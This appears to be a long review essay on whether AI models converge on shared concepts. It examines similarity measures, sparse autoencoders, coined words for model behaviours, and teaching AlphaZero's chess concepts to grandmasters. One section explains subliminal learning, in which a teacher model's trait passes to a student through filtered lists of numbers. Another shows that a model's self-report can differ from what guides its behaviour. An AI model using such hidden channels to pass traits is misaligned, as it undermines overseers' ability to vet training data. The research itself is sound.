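Two unrelated models share some neighbours by chance. With *n* items, each of one model's *k* neighbours has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of also being among the other model's, so this is also their expected score. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, as in the original study, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135. That is about fourteen times the chance level, but the two models still shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten neighbours.

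Other similarity measures have a less obvious chance level. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most widely used, compares two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with a model's width, the number of values in each embedding, even when the two sets of embeddings are unrelated. In a space with many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so the tables of two unrelated models are both nearly uniform and therefore similar.

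Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Since larger models are generally both wider and deeper, their scores would rise even if they were no more alike than smaller ones.

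To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures, which destroys any real correspondence, and recomputed the highest score each time. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), where *s* is the raw score, or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. In 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, and named this view after Aristotle, Plato's student.

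A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the correction itself may have removed some of the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, while the real maximum may come from others. The correction can then subtract too much, and more for some models than for others. The table shows how CKA with vision models changed with model size in four families of language models. A value of 1 means larger models always scored higher, and −1 means they always scored lower.

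| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families, so they consider global convergence an open question. Their evidence does not establish it, however. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically reliable. The results also depended on whether extreme values in the embeddings were clipped, as Huh's team had done. In the BLOOMZ models, CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer both rose with model size when values were clipped (trends of 0.70 and 0.84) but fell when they were not (−1.00 and −0.92). Even the neighbour trend, which survived Gröger's correction,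 is therefore less secure than it first appeared.

### Agreeing on cars but not on which car

In a set of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very close to it. A photograph of a car might have only one other car in the set, and any competent model will find it. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched much larger collections for their neighbours. With 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 for *k* = 1.

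The scores were lower because each model found closer neighbours by its own measure of similarity. The vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Both are sensible choices, but they are different items. The lower scores are still far above chance, which for 15 million items is less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance shows only partial agreement. Vision and language models sorted items into broad kinds almost as consistently as two models of the same type did, but they arranged the items within each kind differently. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions removed this difference.

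Shi and colleagues object that the larger collection changes the test. The ten nearest of 1,000 items are the closest 1 per cent, while the ten nearest of a million are the closest 0.001 per cent. When *k*, the number of neighbours compared, grows with the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable. In their own experiment, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 when they enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384.

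This objection explains why the overlap falls, but the models still disagree. A finer test lowers the score only if the models differ at that finer level. In the same experiment, copies of one language model trained from different random starting points kept nearly the same overlap however large the set became. Pairs of vision models were in between, with a much smaller fall than the vision–language pairs. The two papers are best read together as showing that models of pictures and of text agree on broad categories, but that this agreement breaks down as the distinctions become finer. Similarity to a category's best examples is one of these finer distinctions, so agreement on broad categories is no reason to expect agreement on what is typical.

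### The same neighbours at different distances

Gröger's comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. It built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees had in common.

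After the shuffling correction, tree overlap exceeded chance in all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The team then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At one intermediate setting, where a link 10 per cent longer in one model counted for about 0.39 of a full link, the local score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the global score to 35 per cent. With a rule ten times stricter, both fell to less than 6 per cent, and the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

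This conclusion is better supported for local structure than for global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared. The measure was meant to be global, but it therefore mostly repeated a local one. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi's team could not establish that this match grows with model size.

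Shi and colleagues attribute the whole dispute to differences in how strict the tests are. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and models that agree on the order must agree on the neighbours. But models can agree on the neighbours without agreeing on the order, and on the order without agreeing on the distances. Huh's team claimed that models agree on distances but measured whether they agree on neighbours.

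Two models can agree on which items are nearest neighbours and still produce different categories. Suppose one model places a lime at 0, a lemon at 1 and a brick at 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. The nearest neighbours and the spanning tree are the same in both, but a rule that groups anything within a distance of 5 would put all three together in the first model and leave out the brick in the second.

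Different distances can also be harmless. A network can stretch its internal space in one direction and undo the stretching in the next layer, which changes the distances but not the outputs. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with a very simple network that learns to reproduce its input. Without further constraint, separate runs never agreed on distances or neighbours within a preset tolerance, at any finite amount of training data. When the researchers added a standard penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had enough data. So whether two runs look alike can depend on a detail of training that is unrelated to the categories the network can express. These scores don't replace the direct test of giving both systems the same unfamiliar cases and comparing how they sort them.

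### Why would models agree at all?

Agreement on broad kinds has held up in all these re-examinations, so it needs an explanation. According to the Platonic and natural abstraction hypotheses, the clusters exist in the world and good learners find them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models can't establish this, because it doesn't show what the models represent. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state becomes active for dogs and also for horses in bad light, its activity alone doesn't show whether it represents dogs, with occasional errors, or "dogs or badly lit horses". This would remain unclear even if two networks shared exactly the same state. The evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

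A second explanation emphasizes the pressures on the learner. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system that can pass on only limited information will tend to keep the smallest summary that still connects its observations, and that a system whose inputs may fail will tend to track whatever appears in many of them. Natural latents suit both kinds of system. This resembles convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals develop similar wings because they face similar problems. Under this explanation, a learner with plenty of memory or an unusual task would be under less pressure to adopt the common summary, so agreement isn't guaranteed.

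Alfred Harwood goes further in his 2024 essay "Abstractions are not Natural". He argues that when systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are alike, and that it has little to do with the world being easy to summarise in one particular way. Learners with different senses, surroundings or goals would need different summaries. For example, someone sorting fruit for shipping needs to separate bruised peaches from ripe ones, while someone making jam can treat them as the same.

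Another explanation is that the models may agree because they learn from the same people. People choose what to photograph, put the subject in the middle of the frame and write captions about what interests them. A vision model and a language model could both learn these human choices without either having discovered categories that exist in nature. The items used to test the models reflect the same choices. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement, because a representation depends on the input data as well as on the network. For example, almost any sensible way of grouping Wikipedia pictures would separate beetles, bridges and bishops.

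The finding that better models agree more cannot decide between these explanations, because all of them predict it. A better model captures more of the world, but also more of what people chose to record. More informative experiments would change one thing at a time:

- Train models on records that people neither selected nor described, such as readings from instruments or fixed cameras. If shared human data is the main cause, agreement should fall sharply.
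- Keep the data and change the task. If the world determines the categories, agreement should survive, and if Harwood is right, it should depend on how similar the tasks are.
- Keep the world and change the senses, for example by training one model on touch and another on sound, then test them only on properties that both can detect. This would separate a real difference in categories from a simple lack of information.

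Some existing results bear on these tests, though none is decisive. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed less with language models after further training to assign ImageNet labels. Shi and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of small images with two different mathematical objectives. Even with 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed about neighbours by a standard fixed in advance. Both results favour the view that the learner's task matters, at least for finer structure.

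Models of atoms and molecules learn from physical calculations, so they offer a partial test of convergence without human descriptions. According to Shi and colleagues, Edamadaka and colleagues reported in 2025 that two leading types of these models were strongly aligned, while Li and Walsh found in 2026 that the neighbours of single atoms in crystals hardly overlapped between models. The first team averaged over whole structures and the second compared individual atoms, using different data and measures. The results resemble those for pictures and captions, with agreement at a coarse level but not at a fine one. However, nobody has yet run both measures on the same materials.

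### Would convergence bring machines closer to people?

Even complete convergence among models would not show that they share human categories, because they might all have converged on something else. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, for example, two networks shared a cue for "ship" that consisted of pixel patterns too faint for people to see. Networks of many different designs also shared the weakness with silhouettes. A designer who compared these networks only with each other could mistake their agreement for evidence that they had learned the intended categories.

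Shared labels can also make learning systems converge. If ten companies all used cost as the label for need, as the developers of the hospital program did, better data and larger models would make their programs more alike, including in their errors.

The theorem about natural latents does not exclude such cases either. It applies to a person and a machine only if they make the same predictions about the same things, and a machine that has learned an unintended category may not. Even if they do, translation may still not identify the category the designers wanted, because the world contains many regularities that are equally easy to find. For example, what people approve of is as real a pattern as what is good for them, and probably shows up more clearly in the data. A machine could represent both in a form that people can translate, and the designers would still have to find out which one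 guides its behavior.

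## Do networks use concepts for which people have no word?

A machine-only concept is one that a network uses but people have no ready word for. The faint pixel patterns that helped networks recognise ships are one example. Such concepts are hard to find by looking inside a network, because researchers usually either start from human concepts or use them to describe what they find.

### Probes look for what people already name

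A probe, the simple classifier introduced in the first section, starts from human concepts. To look for "striped" in an image network, researchers collect pictures with and without stripes and train the probe to separate them. As with makeup in the smile-detector study, the boundary gives a candidate direction for "striped". A method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) then shifts a picture's representation along that direction and checks whether the network's output changes. Freiesleben reports in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that TCAV's inventors used it to show that one network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines and another associated aprons with women.

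Freiesleben points out that TCAV cannot search for non-human concepts, because someone has to supply examples of each concept. Also, if basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the direction found for "basketball" may be the direction for "orange". A successful probe shows that the examples can be separated, but not that the network's category has the same boundary as the human one.

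### Sparse autoencoders leave the naming until last

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a few ingredients at a time. For each representation *h*, it produces a long list of values *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, none of them negative, and uses them to add up fixed directions *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, each of length 1. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

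‖*h* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ)‖² + λ(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large values, which in practice leaves most of them at zero. The directions form a dictionary, and each is a candidate feature.

People then have to work out what each entry means by looking at the inputs that produce its highest values, or asking a language model to do so, and writing a label. An entry whose top examples all mention bridges gets the label "bridges", even if it also responds weakly to many other things. If the top examples seem unrelated, the entry may be noise or a concept that people don't share, and people can't tell which from the examples alone.

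Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, say that using human words for a network's concepts risks confirmation bias. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that, OpenAI researchers found, tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept. A new name would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has yet worked out.

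### Does the dictionary describe the network?

A dictionary can also contain entries for which the network has no separate feature. Suppose a network has one direction for "red" and another, at right angles to it, for "square". It represents a red square by adding the two, giving a point √2, or about 1.41, from zero. A dictionary with two entries rebuilds this point from one unit of each, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with room for a third entry can use it for "red square" and rebuild the same point from 1.41 units of that entry alone, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the extra entry. The entry for "red" then stays at zero for red squares, so labelling it "red" would wrongly imply that it responds to them.

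In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones, and in feature absorption, a specific entry takes over cases from a general one. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for language models. The larger ones contained information that the smaller ones had missed, but many of their entries could be broken down further. An entry for "Einstein", for example, could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". None of the sizes they tested gave a complete list of basic features.

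The entries a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same internal numbers from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the dictionaries shared only about 30 per cent of their entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, still lists splitting, absorption and instability across seeds among the method's failure modes.

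A dictionary entry that nobody can name is weak evidence of a machine-only concept. A stronger case would require the entry to reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary with other random seeds, and the network's behaviour to change when they remove the entry. An entry that does not reappear is not necessarily an artefact, since two dictionaries can divide up the same information differently.

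### Must a network that does human tasks use human concepts?

Freiesleben examines an argument that, if correct, would mean that networks have few concepts that people lack. The argument is that networks now do things that only people could once do, such as describing videos. People do these things by using concepts, such as objects and grammatical rules, so networks must have developed the same concepts.

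He objects that a network can reach the right answer in other ways, as the shortcuts described earlier show. But he thinks networks learn more than accidents of the data, because engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks and get excellent results. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He also speculates that humans use far fewer useful concepts than they leave unused, but nobody has measured this, and the trouble with dictionaries shows how hard it would be even to count concepts.

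Freiesleben is more sceptical that single units store human concepts. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and if removing or altering that part changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. A well-known study by Bau and colleagues matched units to concepts by comparing the image regions where a unit was active with the regions that people had labelled. It counted a match when the overlap was as little as 4 per cent of the total area the two regions covered, and even its best examples reached only about 30 per cent. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". When researchers later removed units, performance on the affected class fell by only about 8 per cent on average.

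This evidence is weaker against current methods. Sparse autoencoders look for directions spread over many units, so the weakness of single units doesn't count against them. Freiesleben also mainly discusses networks trained on labels, and he expects networks that generate text or images to represent concepts better. His two requirements still apply to those networks, and much of the evidence for particular concepts, human or not, meets only the first.

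### Do human chess concepts fade in deeper layers?

Chess is a useful test case because its experts have an agreed vocabulary. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a Transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They trained probes to detect six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns), at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

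Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes increasingly alien with depth. A probe for knight outposts does become less accurate in the later layers, but this shows only that the concept is harder to read there, not that an alien concept has replaced it. The last layers must produce a move, and information about an outpost may no longer be needed once the network has used it.

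The probes also limit what we can conclude from the results. The most elaborate probe could read the network's numbers for all 79 items in the input, yet it scored only 57 to 67 per cent on ordinary chess. A simpler probe that read a single item scored 71 to 82 per cent. The elaborate probe could have ignored the other items, so its low score probably reflects the difficulty of training it on few examples. Low accuracy in a deep layer might have a similar cause.

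The team also tested whether the concepts could still be detected in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts chose and labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions for every concept. The abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but the paper's results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging about 7.6. Even as a share of the original accuracy, the largest drop is only 15 per cent.

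A drop of this size suggests that what the probes detect depends partly on familiar arrangements of pieces. It doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. Different experts labelled the two sets of positions and may have applied the concepts differently. The network also plays Chess960 much worse, so it may process those positions badly.

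### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest a different approach, which is to treat the problem as one of communication and coin new words for the concepts that people and machines don't share. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model from Google. The method has four steps:

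1. Freeze all the model's weights and add one new word to its vocabulary. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. Pair each question with a response that shows the concept, such as a flattering one, and with the model's usual response.
3. Adjust only this embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first response and to prefer it to the second.
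4. Ask the model what the word means. Then replace the word with the model's own explanation and measure whether the behaviour stays the same.

The last step matters because the model may make up an explanation. Each explanation's score is the share of the gap it closes between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. If the usual answer has 43 sentences and the examples have one, an explanation that leads to a 22-sentence answer scores 50 per cent. The table gives the scores for seven concepts, with 100 test questions for each.

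| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The long explanations did nearly as well as the trained words, though Gemma had never seen a description of any of the concepts. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped by writing the final explanations from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Hewitt's post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* also cautions that nobody yet knows when to expect such self-descriptions to work.

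All seven concepts already have English names, so these results show only that a model can describe concepts people know. Two other experiments come closer to showing that it can reveal unfamiliar ones. In one, the researchers trained a word for "responses to which a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability", a property people can define but would struggle to recognise. The model produced such responses 67 per cent of the time when prompted with the word, compared with 28 per cent when it saw five examples instead. In the other, from the earlier position paper, Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. Asking for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense raised Gemma's average score to 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The difference is small, but the word stands for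 the model's own standard.

In these experiments the model could read its new word but not write it, so it could not use the word to give people information. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains both the model's input and its output for the new word, but to control unwanted traits, not to discover concepts.

### What is a "lack" answer?

The method's most striking result came from an early, informal experiment. The researchers had trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. It suggested "lack", which did shorten its answers, although the word had looked like a mistake. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to a single sentence. Asked for a "lack" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The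 word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to a concept but reliably makes a model behave as if someone had asked for it. The concept here is brevity, for which people already have several words, but they would not have predicted that "lack" would produce it. According to Hewitt's post, "lack" matched the terse tone of the training examples better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

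Some of the effect may arise because almost any odd request for a particular kind of answer might make a model less wordy. In the later, more systematic tests, "accurate" closed 27 per cent of the gap for short answers, though the researchers had chosen it as a starting point because it had nothing to do with length. The choice of word still matters, since asking for "a text answer" closed 60 per cent of the gap for single sentences, while asking for "a record answer" closed none of it. A fair test of "lack" would compare it with many random words that the model had not suggested.

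The starting word may also explain some of the stranger synonyms. For short answers, where the new word began as a copy of "accurate", Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For frequent use of "like", where the new word began as a copy of "single", it gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms look more like remnants of the starting word than evidence of what the model had learned. "Statement" and "declaration", which Gemma gave for single sentences, are harder to explain this way, and they closed 86 and 51 per cent of the gap.

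The word "lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini, which suggests that the link is not specific to one set of weights. However, both models come from Google and may have learned from much of the same data. Testing another company's models would give better evidence of whether machines in general share the link.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of communication between models, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they trained a "student" model on the lists, and the student became fonder of owls too. The effect appeared mostly when teacher and student had started from the same underlying model.

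A model with only two weights shows why the starting point matters. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1), and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights to (1.2, 1.1). The input (1, 0) represents a question about owls, to which the teacher now answers 1.2 and the student 1. The input (1, 2) represents a request for numbers, to which the teacher answers 3.4 and the student 3.

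The student trains on the teacher's answer to the request for numbers. Each weight changes by one-tenth of the error multiplied by its input, so the weights change by (0.04, 0.08). The student's answer about owls rises to 1.04, closer to the teacher's, though its training included nothing about owls. A student that started with weights (3, 0) would also answer 3 to the request for numbers and receive the same correction, but its answer about owls would move from 3 to 3.04, further from the teacher's 1.2.

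Not every input moves the answer about owls in the right direction. But if teacher and student share a starting point, a small correction on any input *x* is proportional to (Δ · *x*)*x*, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. The correction's overlap with Δ is therefore proportional to (Δ · *x*)², which is never negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for neural networks.

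Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that machines share a private language. The trait has an ordinary human name, and the numbers seem to transmit it because they reflect small changes to one particular set of weights. By contrast, a new network trained from scratch could learn the pixel patterns for ships and use them on real photographs. Hewitt and colleagues suggest studying such signals by training new words on them. For now, people cannot tell whether training data is harmless just by reading it.

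### What can a model put into words?

Asking a model about its concepts can reveal only those it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines which concepts several of Anthropic's Claude models can report. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a model's internal numbers at a given layer would alter the model's tendency to say each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text. Averaging these estimates over a thousand texts gives each word a direction at each layer. The researchers then describe the model's state at any moment as a combination of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

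For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The concept found with the lens therefore affected the answer, which a probe alone could not have shown.

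These directions never captured more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but the part they captured had a large effect on what the model could report. In one test, the model selected an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. The researchers split the model's representation of each item into the part that the word directions captured and the remainder. Swapping the captured part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, which carried about 93 per cent of the variation.

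Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the reportable part mostly handled syntax and other routine bookkeeping. The other 90 per cent of the variation therefore can't be assumed to consist of machine-only concepts, and a share of variation is not a count of concepts in any case. In one experiment, the information was as ordinary as the length of a line. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same replacement now changed its answer to 65.

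Line length is an ordinary human concept, and the model could report it on request. But the model used one representation to guide its line breaks and another to answer the question. A model's account of its own concepts can therefore be correct and still leave out what guided its behaviour. This makes it hard to discover a model's guiding categories by interviewing it, with or without new words.

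The lens is also biased towards human concepts, because its output is limited to words in the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. At some points the top words made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether they were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something real that they had failed to recognise. A concept used only by the machine might appear at these points, but the lens cannot identify it as one.

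### Unnamed or unnameable?

People often lack a word for something, and often this doesn't matter. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy and friendly sort of warmth. English has no single word for it, but English speakers can understand it from a description. In their position paper, they accept that any concept may be describable in natural language, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that short words are more useful because people can combine them, as "house" combines with other words to make "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for coining words, but it doesn't support the claim in their title that people can't understand AI with the vocabulary they have.

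A network's weights and the rules for using them exactly describe every category it computes, but nobody could use that description to sort pictures by eye. The useful question is whether a person given a description can sort new cases as the network does. The plug-in test doesn't answer this, because it measures whether another prompt steers a model. "A lack answer" passes that test fairly well, but a human writer would learn very little from it.

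Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, a concept that only machines use may become human as soon as somebody learns it, as some chess grandmasters have done with concepts taken from the program AlphaZero. The pixel patterns for ships are harder to classify, because researchers can define them and show that networks use them but still not see a ship in them. A new word can help people share a machine's concept if a word is all they lack, but not if the description is too long to use or their eyes don't register the difference.

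## Can people learn to see what machines see?

People can learn a distinction from a machine in three ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Suppose a program sorts mushrooms into safe and poisonous better than any expert. Someone who studies its output might memorise its answers for particular mushrooms (imitation), learn to sort new mushrooms as it does (application), or find out what makes the poisonous ones poisonous (understanding). Researchers can test application by giving people new cases, which in the best-known experiment were chess puzzles.

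### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

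They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. A concept that explained the disagreement was probably one that the program had learned late in its training. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers such that

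*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ for its numbers after *t* moves of a worse one. The product measures how strongly a position shows the candidate concept, so the preferred line must always show at least as much of it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Many directions can meet these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A direction made up entirely of zeros would also qualify, so a search like this has to demand some minimum difference.)

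Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, and the team used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether another player could learn the concept a direction represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions showing the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

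The second filter tested for novelty. The team used one set of directions to summarise positions from AlphaZero's games and another to summarise positions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set always reconstructed it better, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

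The novelty filter compares games rather than knowledge, and a grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely get into a position where it works. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, and that the novelty may be in the kind of position where AlphaZero applies them.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

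The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came first and which came last. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

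| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last puzzles were new, so the players could not have solved them by remembering AlphaZero's answers. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits the published counts has a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain is therefore less certain than the reported error implies, and it is less certain still because all thirteen results come from only four people.

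The study's main weakness is that it did not control for practice. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, or studied unrelated positions in between. Schut and colleagues concede that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that players at this level do so anyway. That may be true of their ordinary analysis, but players who have just seen several positions where AlphaZero's move was not the natural one have also learned what kind of move is likely to be correct on the test.

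The team did run such a comparison on the machine students. Students trained on a concept's positions learned that concept faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But the first group also improved more on random positions, which suggests that the selected puzzles are good chess lessons in general. This may also explain some of the grandmasters' improvement. A better test would teach one concept to half the players and another concept to the other half, then give everyone new puzzles for both. If the players had learned the specific concepts, each half would improve more on the concept it was taught.

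The grandmasters' comments show that they could follow AlphaZero's plans once they had seen them. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, whereas White would be lost without that pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

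A player can understand a move without understanding the concept behind it. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They describe this concept loosely as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, which also describes a lot of ordinary good chess. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that players can apply the concepts, though it had no control group, and little evidence that they understand them.

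### A cancer pattern tested against survival

The chess experiment used AlphaZero both to teach and to grade, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Medicine offers a more independent test, because researchers can check whether a pattern that a network finds in tissue predicts what happens to patients.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network on microscope images from 3,652 patients with intermediate-stage cancer. They supplied the patients' survival times but did not specify which image features the network should use. Standard medical information, such as the depth of the tumour and its spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the network's risk scores.

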